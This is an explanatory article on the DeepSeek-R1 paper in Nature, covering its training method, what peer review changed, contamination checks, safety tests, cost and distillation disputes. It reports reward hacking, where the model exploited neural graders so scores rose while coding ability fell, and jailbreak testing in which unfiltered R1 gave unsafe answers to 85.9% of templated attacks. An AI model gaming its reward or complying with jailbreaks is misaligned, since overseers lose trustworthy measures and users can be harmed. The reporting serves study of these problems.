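# The DeepSeek-R1 paper in Nature and the debate over peer review of frontier AI models

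## The R1 paper and what "first peer-reviewed" means

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, built it for mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps of reasoning. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) made the model available on its website and released it for download with a technical report. Two days later the company posted the report to a public repository as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint, which is a paper made public before peer review or without it. Eight specialists then refereed the paper for the journal *Nature*, which published a revised version on 17 September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). *Nature* also published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies.

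By then R1 was already very widely used. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and run or modify the model on their own machines. An open-weight release can leave the training data and some of the code private, and DeepSeek published only samples of R1's data, although its announcement used the phrase "fully open-source". Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, more than any other open-weight model. Her story, which also ran in Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, put R1's training cost at $294,000, a figure DeepSeek had not given before.

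The phrase "peer-reviewed model", which spread with the news, is therefore shorthand. The referees judged a manuscript about R1, along with its long supplement, months after DeepSeek publicly released the model.

### How developers usually announce a model

Most companies at the frontier (those whose general-purpose models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time) announce a new model with a post on their own website and their own technical document. The document may be a preprint, but it is now more often a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually issued on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers two versions of a single model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards. System cards have become important enough for outside groups to study. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics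 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and for how far a reader could verify them, without testing the models.

No common standard sets what such a document must contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documentation from five developers and found large differences in scope, depth and structure. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, with attack tests by several outside organisations. xAI's for Grok 4.1 dealt mostly with refusals, resistance to manipulation and dangerous uses, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 described the system as a whole in the most detail. Some of this work is careful, and outsiders do some of it, but the company chooses the topics, decides when the document is finished and publishes it.

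Peer review takes the last two of those decisions away from the company. An editor picks independent experts as referees, who read the manuscript and send back criticisms and requests. The authors respond and revise, and the editor decides whether to publish. Readers of most journals see only the published paper. *Nature* has let authors publish the exchange alongside the paper since 2020, and in an editorial of 16 June 2025 it made this automatic for all new submissions. DeepSeek had submitted its manuscript before that date, so it could have kept the exchange private.

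### How DeepSeek trained R1

Several later disputes about the paper concern details of R1's training. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. According to the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the base model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. That text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers on purpose.

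Developers commonly follow this stage with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate curated example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training adjusts it to favour those that earn a reward. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for an experimental model, R1-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Guo and colleagues suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and rethinking involved in solving a hard problem.

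The reward for R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to train a second neural network to grade the answers because the team had found that long training runs lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit such a grader by producing text that scores well without being better.

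A score is only useful for training if there is something to compare it with. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a separate model, usually about as large as the main one, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek used a cheaper method that its researchers had introduced in 2024, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers, and the method compares every answer with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage, *A*:

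*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the reward for that answer, *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two other terms in the full formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose also that all 16 answers follow the format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean is then 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.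 If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +3.87, because a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. (The formula gives zero divided by zero, which software in practice treats as zero.) The same happens when all 16 are right. The method can therefore only strengthen solutions that the model already finds some of the time, though the model can solve harder questions as it improves. This fits DeepSeek's own explanation that the mathematics and code in the base model's training text had enabled it to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Any account of where R1's ability came from therefore has to consider the base model's data as well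 as the reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek ran this procedure for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions and 512 answers at each step. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Over the run, the answers grew much longer and included more checking and backtracking. At one point the use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

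However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore reintroduced example data for R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next came supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Many were model-generated solutions that remained after DeepSeek discarded the bad ones, and others did not involve reasoning. In a second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added neural graders for helpfulness and safety to the fixed rules for mathematics and code. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had seen reward hacking when they ran for longer.

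The scores that Guo and colleagues report for each stage show the effect of the additions. On the AIME, the final R1 reached 79.8%, hardly better than R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. The large gain was in general usefulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a comparison model, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero, which had seen no worked examples after its base training, therefore already had most of the reasoning ability. This is good evidence for the paper's main scientific claim, but that claim is about R1-Zero. Press accounts often confused the two models. Scientific American, for example, reported that DeepSeek created R1 through pure reinforcement learning, although the R1 that millions of people downloaded had also learned from a large set of curated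 examples.

### Was it the first?

Gibney wrote that R1 was apparently the first "major LLM" (large language model) to go through peer review. An AI governance researcher who later published a critique of the paper recalled in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that people had hailed R1 as the first peer-reviewed "mainstream" model. *Nature*'s editors were more careful, writing in an accompanying editorial that none of the most widely used models had been through review at a research journal. Each version includes a qualifier, and the claim would be false without it.

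The clearest counterexample is GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With 175 billion parameters, it was far larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and was a frontier model by any reasonable definition. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Such conferences are main venues for peer review in computer science, and referees assess submissions much as they do at a journal. The four referee reports, public as NeurIPS's reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), contain substantive criticism. One referee called the work "virtually irreproducible" for all but a few industrial laboratories. The same referee objected that the paper described in an appendix, rather than in the main text, a programming error that had leaked some test questions into the training data. (Such leaks,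 called data contamination, inflate test scores.) Another referee saw little scientific insight beyond the effect of scale. The summary accompanying the decision, NeurIPS's meta-review of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), acknowledges the reproducibility problem and the limited insight, but recommends acceptance on the strength of the experiments.

So outside experts had refereed a frontier model, GPT-3, five years before R1, and anyone can read their reports. DeepSeek's researchers almost certainly knew this, since the GPT-3 paper in the NeurIPS proceedings is the first item in their reference list. The editorial's wording is still accurate because NeurIPS is a conference, not a journal. The difference matters, since a journal can send a manuscript back for several rounds of revision while a conference has to decide by a fixed date, but it is smaller than most readers would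 expect from the word "first".

R1 was not the first large language model in *Nature* either. In July 2023 the journal published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), on Google's medical model Med-PaLM. The researchers had used a small number of examples to adapt Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, to medicine. A panel of clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% for Flan-PaLM before the adaptation and 92.9% for answers by other clinicians. It is fair to reply that Med-PaLM is a specialised model, and that the paper is about answering medical questions rather than how the underlying general model was made.

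The reply doesn't work for PaLM, the general model itself. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and reported the best results to date on hundreds of tests of language understanding and generation. Google trained the model on 6,144 of its own AI chips. PaLM was general-purpose and at the frontier when Google announced it, which makes it a stronger counterexample than either GPT-3 or Med-PaLM. It also rules out the narrower claim that R1 was the first general-purpose frontier model to pass journal review.

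PaLM did not have as large a public as R1. Google did not release PaLM's weights, whereas R1 was the most downloaded open-weight model on Hugging Face. Only the editors' own claim holds up, that R1 was the first of the most widely used large language models to go through peer review at a research journal. "Most widely used" has no sharp boundary, and it describes the model's popularity, not the rigour of the review. The published reviewer reports and replies are better evidence of that rigour than the word "first".

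## The case for peer review, and what the referees changed

The *Nature* editorial *Bring us your LLMs* used the R1 paper to argue that more AI companies should submit their models to journals. It contrasts peer review, in which referees can question the authors and ask for more evidence, with system cards, which only inform readers.

The editors also see review as a check on how companies test their models. They complain that developers who choose benchmarks (standard tests) that favor their own models are "marking their own homework", a phrase quoted in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). A referee who knows the field can also ask whether test questions leaked into the training data. The editors tell companies worried about trade secrets that review only requires them to back up their claims. R1 supports this point, since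 it passed review even though DeepSeek released only samples of its training data.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the eight referees, wanted more such papers for safety reasons. He told Scientific American that unless companies routinely share much of this process publicly, it becomes very hard to tell whether their systems pose risks. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that other firms should do the same as DeepSeek. She told the South China Morning Post that she hoped frontier developers would "go beyond" technical reports and system cards "with few details". Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms.

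Both *Nature* and Hugging Face stand to gain if more companies follow DeepSeek, but their argument is easy to test. If referees draw out information that companies would otherwise keep back, the September paper should contain things that the January preprint lacked. DeepSeek submitted its manuscript on 14 February 2025, and the referees commented on it over several rounds. A difference between the two versions does not prove that a referee asked for it, because authors also revise on their own account. (The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* carries the revised text, so anyone repeating the comparison needs the version from January 2025.)

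### Wording and technical detail

Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the referees by cutting back on language that treats the model as a person. The January preprint ended its discussion of the "aha moment" by saying that reinforcement learning could unlock "new levels of intelligence", which the revised text changes to "higher levels of capabilities". In the supplement, Guo and colleagues now warn that R1's chatty, first-person reasoning may lead users to trust it more than they should. They explain that DeepSeek engineered this style, largely to make the product pleasant to use, and that it is not a sign of human-like intelligence. The revised paper keeps plenty of the old language, including references to the model's "self-evolution" and the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

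The evidence for the "aha moment" changed more substantially. The January version gave a single example, in which the model interrupted itself partway through an algebra problem. For the revised version, three people drew up a list of ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and the researchers counted them during training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

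The word counts are better evidence than an anecdote, but DeepSeek reports totals rather than rates per thousand words, so longer answers would raise the counts even if the style stayed the same. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to the point where the count for "wait" began to rise sharply. The longer limit may also explain a change in R1-Zero's headline result. Its reported accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition, rose from 71.0% in the January preprint to 77.9% in the *Nature* paper, which describes a jump in performance at that same step.

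The referees' comments also led DeepSeek to say more about its training data. The supplement lists the questions DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. The researchers explain there that they left out mathematical proofs because proofs could not easily be checked. The supplement also gives the settings for each training run, which matter to anyone trying to repeat the work.

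Some of the new details are unflattering to DeepSeek. The revised paper gives scores for three intermediate versions of R1. The first, which had learned from the readable examples, scored only 59.0% on the AIME, far below R1-Zero, and the next round of reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%. The examples that made R1 pleasant to read therefore made it worse at mathematics at first, a drop that readers of the January preprint could not have measured. A new graph shows a case of reward hacking, in which the model's marks from the helpfulness grader rose during training while its performance on programming problems fell.

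The $294,000 training cost drew more press attention than any of these details, but the published accounts of the review do not attribute its disclosure to a referee.

### Did R1 train on the test questions?

According to the editorial, the referees asked whether data contamination might have inflated R1's scores, a problem the January preprint did not discuss. Guo and colleagues write in the supplement that DeepSeek filtered the web pages and code files in the base model's training data, removing any text that shared a run of ten consecutive words or word pieces (a 10-gram) with a test question or its reference solution. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later training stages, DeepSeek took its mathematics questions only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter.

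If a test included the question "How many positive integers less than 500 are divisible by neither 3 nor 7?", the filter would catch a web page that copied it, because the page would share the ten words from "How" to "by". It would miss a page that reworded the question as "Count the whole numbers from 1 to 499 that are not multiples of 3 or 7", because the two versions share no run of ten words. It would also miss a Chinese translation. The filter can also remove a harmless page that happens to share a stock phrase with a test. The figure of six million therefore gives some idea of how widely DeepSeek searched, but little idea of how many leaked questions there were or how many remain.

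DeepSeek admits that its filter cannot stop paraphrases of test questions, so benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. That caveat should also cover the 2024 AIME, the source of the paper's best-known result, because the exam took place early that year and the base model's training text runs to July 2024. Paraphrased AIME questions, or online discussions of them, could have entered the data in those months. Elsewhere in the supplement, the researchers acknowledge that variations of test questions may remain in the data and give this as their reason for trying newer tests.

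A test that did not exist when the model was trained is much stronger evidence than a filter, because the model cannot have memorised it. The January preprint already included something close to such a test: R1 scored 65.9% on programming problems dating from August 2024 to January 2025. The revised paper adds two mathematics competitions, the 2025 AIME and its easier qualifying contest, the AMC 12. The AIME took place after R1's release, while the AMC 12 took place in November 2024, before the release but after the base model's training text ends.

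R1 got an average of 11.3 of the 15 AIME questions right, or 75%, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1 and 6.2 for human participants. It scored 143.7 out of 150 on the AMC 12, and the two results together would have qualified a student for the United States Mathematical Olympiad. R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so its score fell by less than one question out of 15. If most of its 2024 score had come from memorised answers, the drop should have been far larger.

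In the same results, the score of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base model as R1, fell from 39.2% on the 2024 AIME to 22% on the 2025 exam. Leaked questions could have helped V3 in 2024, or the 2025 exam may have suited it less well. Fifteen questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

This change best supports the editors. The referees asked a specific question, and DeepSeek's answer included a result that anyone can check by downloading R1 and giving it the 2025 test. After refereeing the paper, Kambhampati still told Science News that a fixed set of problems cannot accurately measure reasoning, because a model may have memorised the answers. His objection has less force against a new test, but only until the test's questions are online.

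### The safety section

The January preprint contained no safety evaluation. The editors write that referees pointed out the lack of information about safety tests, and the final supplement has a long section on them. DeepSeek collected some of the scores in that section in April 2025, two months after submitting the manuscript, which fits the editors' account.

The section covers both R1 itself and R1 behind the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter first compares a user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange and eleven safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which assesses whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer. People who download the weights don't get this filter with them.

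Guo and colleagues compared R1 with five other models on six public safety benchmarks, which cover topics such as self-harm, social bias and help with crime. They took the scores for four of these from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University, and ran the other two themselves. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the filter, about the same as its rivals, and 85.9 without it.

HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, accounts for the entire gap between R1's average of 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it. R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the filter and only 35.0 without it, and a fall of 54.3 points on one test out of six lowers the average by about 9. DeepSeek gives no separate unfiltered scores for the other five benchmarks. If the filter also helped on any of them, R1's true unfiltered average is below 85.9.

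DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to copyright questions. R1 does not refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", for example, and the benchmark counts this as unsafe. Reciting song lyrics is far less worrying than helping to make explosives, but copyright is only one of the areas that HarmBench covers, and DeepSeek does not break the score down by area. R1's visible reasoning also seems to account for much of the poor result. When DeepSeek's researchers judged only the final answers, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0 to 58.0.

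The results are clearer on DeepSeek's own test set of 1,120 questions. The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, then translated all 560 into English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classed each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and it agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They attached jailbreak templates to the questions at random from a set of 2,232.

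| Model | HarmBench score (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 89.3 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 without the filter | 35.0 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 67.0 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 83.0 | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 84.0 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
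| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.7% | 26.2% |

Copyright cannot explain these results, because the unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, the worst rate of any model in the comparison. This category covers violence, drugs and cybercrime but not intellectual property. The filter lowers the rate to 6.6%, and DeepSeek's claim that R1 does "exceptionally well" in this category is true only with the filter. A drawback of the filter is that R1 refused 87.3% of the time when faced with jailbreaks.

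The figures without the filter matter most for anyone who downloads R1. DeepSeek recommends that developers add a similar filter to services they build on the model, and a responsible company may well do so, but a person who wants help with a crime will not. The closed models in the table had their owners' filters in place, so Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, is a fairer comparison for the bare R1. Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts and R1 to 85.9%. DeepSeek says that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people run them without a filter, but that does not explain the gap between these two. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% without the filter, so the likely cause is something in R1's later training.

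DeepSeek added an ethics statement to the paper that describes R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for plain questions and for a further test in 50 languages, in which the unfiltered R1 earned 74.2% of the available points and GPT-4o earned 75.2%. It is badly wrong for jailbreaks, where R1's rate of unsafe answers was nearly three times GPT-4o's. Peer review did not correct the description, but it led DeepSeek to publish the jailbreak results that contradict it.

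According to the editorial, the referees had also noted that the manuscript gave no estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. The obvious method is further fine-tuning, since anyone with the open weights can train the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. DeepSeek could have estimated how easy this is by fine-tuning R1 on larger and larger sets of such examples and measuring the rate of unsafe answers each time, but the final safety section contains no such experiment. In the ethics statement of the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek concedes that fine-tuning could undo the model's protections, and the jailbreak results show how weak those protections already are against someone who changes only the prompt. DeepSeek does not say how many examples, or how much computing, it would take to remove them.

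## The sceptical case: what the referees could not check

R1's weights are public, so a referee who doubted one of its scores could download the model and rerun the test. Referees could not determine from the weights what the training cost or which texts went into it, and the evidence for both is on DeepSeek's own computers. They can ask about that evidence and look for contradictions in the answers, but they do not audit a company's records. The review made DeepSeek's claims about cost and data clearer and more detailed, but it did not verify them.

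### What the $294,000 covers

Guo and colleagues set out the cost in a paragraph and a small table. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip). Training R1 took about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU hours, and creating the example data took another 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by $2, an assumed hourly rent for one H800, to get $294,000. At $3 an hour, the total would be $441,000.

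The sum excludes the cost of training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put that training at 2.788 million GPU hours, also priced at $2 each.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 chips for 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 chips for 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Published figure** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
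| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| **Total with V3** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The published figure is therefore 5% of the chip-time cost of building R1 from scratch. It is still useful to a developer that already has a strong base model, such as V3's, which anyone can download.

Even the larger total covers only the final runs. DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. It also tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Grading each step of a solution also failed, as did searching through possible steps the way game-playing programs search through moves. The table leaves out all of this work, along with salaries and the price of buying chips.

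Some reports made the figure sound more impressive than it is. A subheading in Scientific American credited DeepSeek with making the model for $300,000, although the article below it added about $6 million for the base model. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* paired the $294,000 with a final run of 80 hours on 512 chips. That run cost only $82,000. Most of the money went on R1-Zero, the experimental model that few people use.

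Months before the disclosure, when some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined whether the company's numbers were believable. It estimated how many operations were needed to train the base model, V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have done that in the reported time at about 23% of their top speed. If the reported hours had been far too few for the work, the implied speed would have been implausibly high. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high.

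Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's later figure. It had assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model generated 65,536 answers at each training step, and called this its largest source of uncertainty. R1-Zero actually generated 512 per step. Over the whole run, R1-Zero generated about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed, but its reported cost was about a fifth of the estimate, so each answer took some 20 times as much chip time as expected. Longer answers would explain part of the difference, and chips sitting idle while the longest answers finished may explain more.

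The reported hours are more than enough for the reported work, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have understated them. However, the hours, the number of steps and the number of answers all come from DeepSeek. Without the company's logs, a referee could establish only that these figures are consistent with one another.

Admirers of R1 can fairly point out that even the fuller total of $5.87 million is well below the tens of millions of dollars that Scientific American gave as the cost of rival models. But the rivals' costs are outside estimates, and a fair comparison would have to leave out their failed experiments, as R1's total does.

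### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

When R1 came out, press reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can save a great deal of work. In DeepSeek's own experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's outputs instead.

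DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the base model had picked up answers by those models from the web. It said it did not add these answers on purpose, but that statement covers only the "cooldown phase", the last part of base training. However, Guo and colleagues also say that the base model's data contained no synthetic text other than what was already on the web.

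Outsiders can do little to test these statements because DeepSeek has not published the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on disclosure, found that DeepSeek had not made clear whether it gathered material such as the e-books itself or took it from existing public datasets.

The base model's training text ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. Web pages in that text could therefore have contained answers from older models such as GPT-4o, but not from o1. OpenAI also hides o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. If DeepSeek did use o1's answers, they were most likely among the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune R1. R1-Zero, the model on which the paper's main claim depends, skipped that stage, so the suspicion is much weaker for it.

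Guo and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from o1's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, while the version that Alibaba had tuned in the usual way scored 7.9% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but weaker evidence about R1, which scored far higher and started from a different base model.

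Two researchers quoted by Scientific American found DeepSeek's case persuasive. Huan Sun called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek had no need to copy OpenAI, but replication by other laboratories cannot establish whether it did so anyway.

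Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to answer it from the models themselves. Their method relies on the fact that a model gets better at predicting the kind of text it trains on. For each possible teacher, the researchers compute a score:

score = *L*(older model) − *L*(R1)

Here *L* measures how badly a model predicts the teacher's text, averaged over tokens, so a high score means that R1 predicts the text much better than an older relative does. The teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. Rawat and colleagues tested the method on seven models whose makers had openly trained them on R1's outputs, and it identified R1 among ten candidates every time.

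o1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview came near the top when Rawat and colleagues applied the method to R1. They also tested for o1's tendency to use unusual characters, and R1 showed the same pattern strongly. They call these results preliminary. One reason for caution is that their method assumes a single teacher and a final stage of fine-tuning, while R1's training had several stages. The older relative, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is also much smaller than R1, and anything DeepSeek changed between the two models could affect the scores.

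Another difficulty is that o1's reasoning is hidden. When the researchers tested only R1's final answers, the method stopped identifying R1 as the teacher of the seven known models. Hidden reasoning should therefore have made o1 harder to detect, which makes its high rank notable. But two reasoning models may rank together only because such models write alike. One of the researchers also works at OpenAI, which helped fund the project. The study gives a reason to ask DeepSeek more questions, but it does not show that DeepSeek's answer to the referees was false.

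New accusations followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically harvested its models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of the announcement, put DeepSeek's share at over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, aimed at Claude's reasoning.

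If true, the accusations make DeepSeek's general assurances harder to trust, but they do not show how it trained R1. Anthropic's complaint concerns Claude, whereas the dispute over R1 is about OpenAI's models. Also, outputs collected after January 2025 cannot have gone into the model that the referees assessed. Account records from 2024 would be much better evidence, but OpenAI would hold them, not a journal.

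### Undocumented data, fixed tests and responsibility

The missing data is also Huimin Peng's first complaint in *Examining methodological rigor, ethical governance, and scientific claims* (2026), a critical commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* on the R1 paper. Peng, of Guilin Medical University, praises R1's technical contribution but argues that the paper falls short on transparency, safety and accountability. Peng also questions R1's novelty and cost-efficiency, and the paper's peer review.

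In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the commentary, Peng compares undisclosed training data to a chemistry experiment with unnamed reagents. Peng writes that the supplement gives the number of mathematics and programming questions but does not explain exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it contains bias or copyrighted work. Peng wants developers to complete a standard form covering data sources, cleaning and legal compliance.

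*Nature*'s editors hold that companies need only back up their claims and can keep their trade secrets. This is reasonable for many claims. Anyone can test R1 on a new exam, for example, without knowing what was in its training data. The standard works less well for the paper's main claim, that reinforcement learning produced the reasoning, because outsiders cannot tell how much of R1-Zero's ability came from reasoning text in the base model's training data. The referees could have asked for a breakdown of that text by type and source without asking DeepSeek to release it.

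Peng's second complaint is that DeepSeek's safety tests, though thorough, are all static, while real attackers look for new methods. This is partly unfair, because DeepSeek did test R1 with jailbreaks. But it used ready-made templates chosen at random, whereas a determined attacker would read each refusal and try a different wording. The difference hardly matters for the model without a filter, which the templates usually defeated anyway, but it matters more for DeepSeek's own service, which has one. Someone who can probe the filter repeatedly might do much better than the templates did, so the 4.3% rate of unsafe answers is a poor guide to how well the filter would resist such an attacker.

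The third complaint, that the paper does not discuss who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content, is the weakest as a criticism of the referees. A referee can ask authors to describe a risk but cannot assign legal responsibility for it. DeepSeek's advice that developers add their own filters leaves those developers with much of the practical burden. Peng's proposals, which include independent auditing and ethics review by people from several disciplines, go well beyond what a journal normally asks of its referees.

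### Do right answers show how a model reasons?

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, accepts much of what DeepSeek reported but disputes what it means. He welcomed the company's openness, telling Science News that "that's how science is supposed to work". In the same interview he said it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. His main objection is that the reward depends on the final answer, not on how the model reached it.

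Kambhampati is worried by how the training method assigns credit. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so if a right answer includes a long detour that contributed nothing, training makes the detour more likely along with the useful steps. Sound steps in a wrong answer become less likely, because they share its negative advantage. He told Science News that it is strange to train a system in this way and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

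He also offers a simpler explanation for the gains. A good base model may already have the right answer among its 15 or so most likely guesses, and training then moves that answer to the top. If so, the model could score higher without learning a new way of reasoning.

Leslie (2025), in the journal *Engineering*, reports that Kambhampati and his colleagues dislike "chains of thought", the usual name for the text that R1 writes before it answers, because it implies a likeness to the steps of human reasoning. They compare the text to "better formatted and spelled human scratch work".

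DeepSeek did try to reward the reasoning steps. Guo and colleagues explain that they gave up because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Training a neural network to judge the steps also led to reward hacking. They therefore had practical reasons for rewarding only answers, but those reasons do not make the model's written reasoning a reliable record of how it works.

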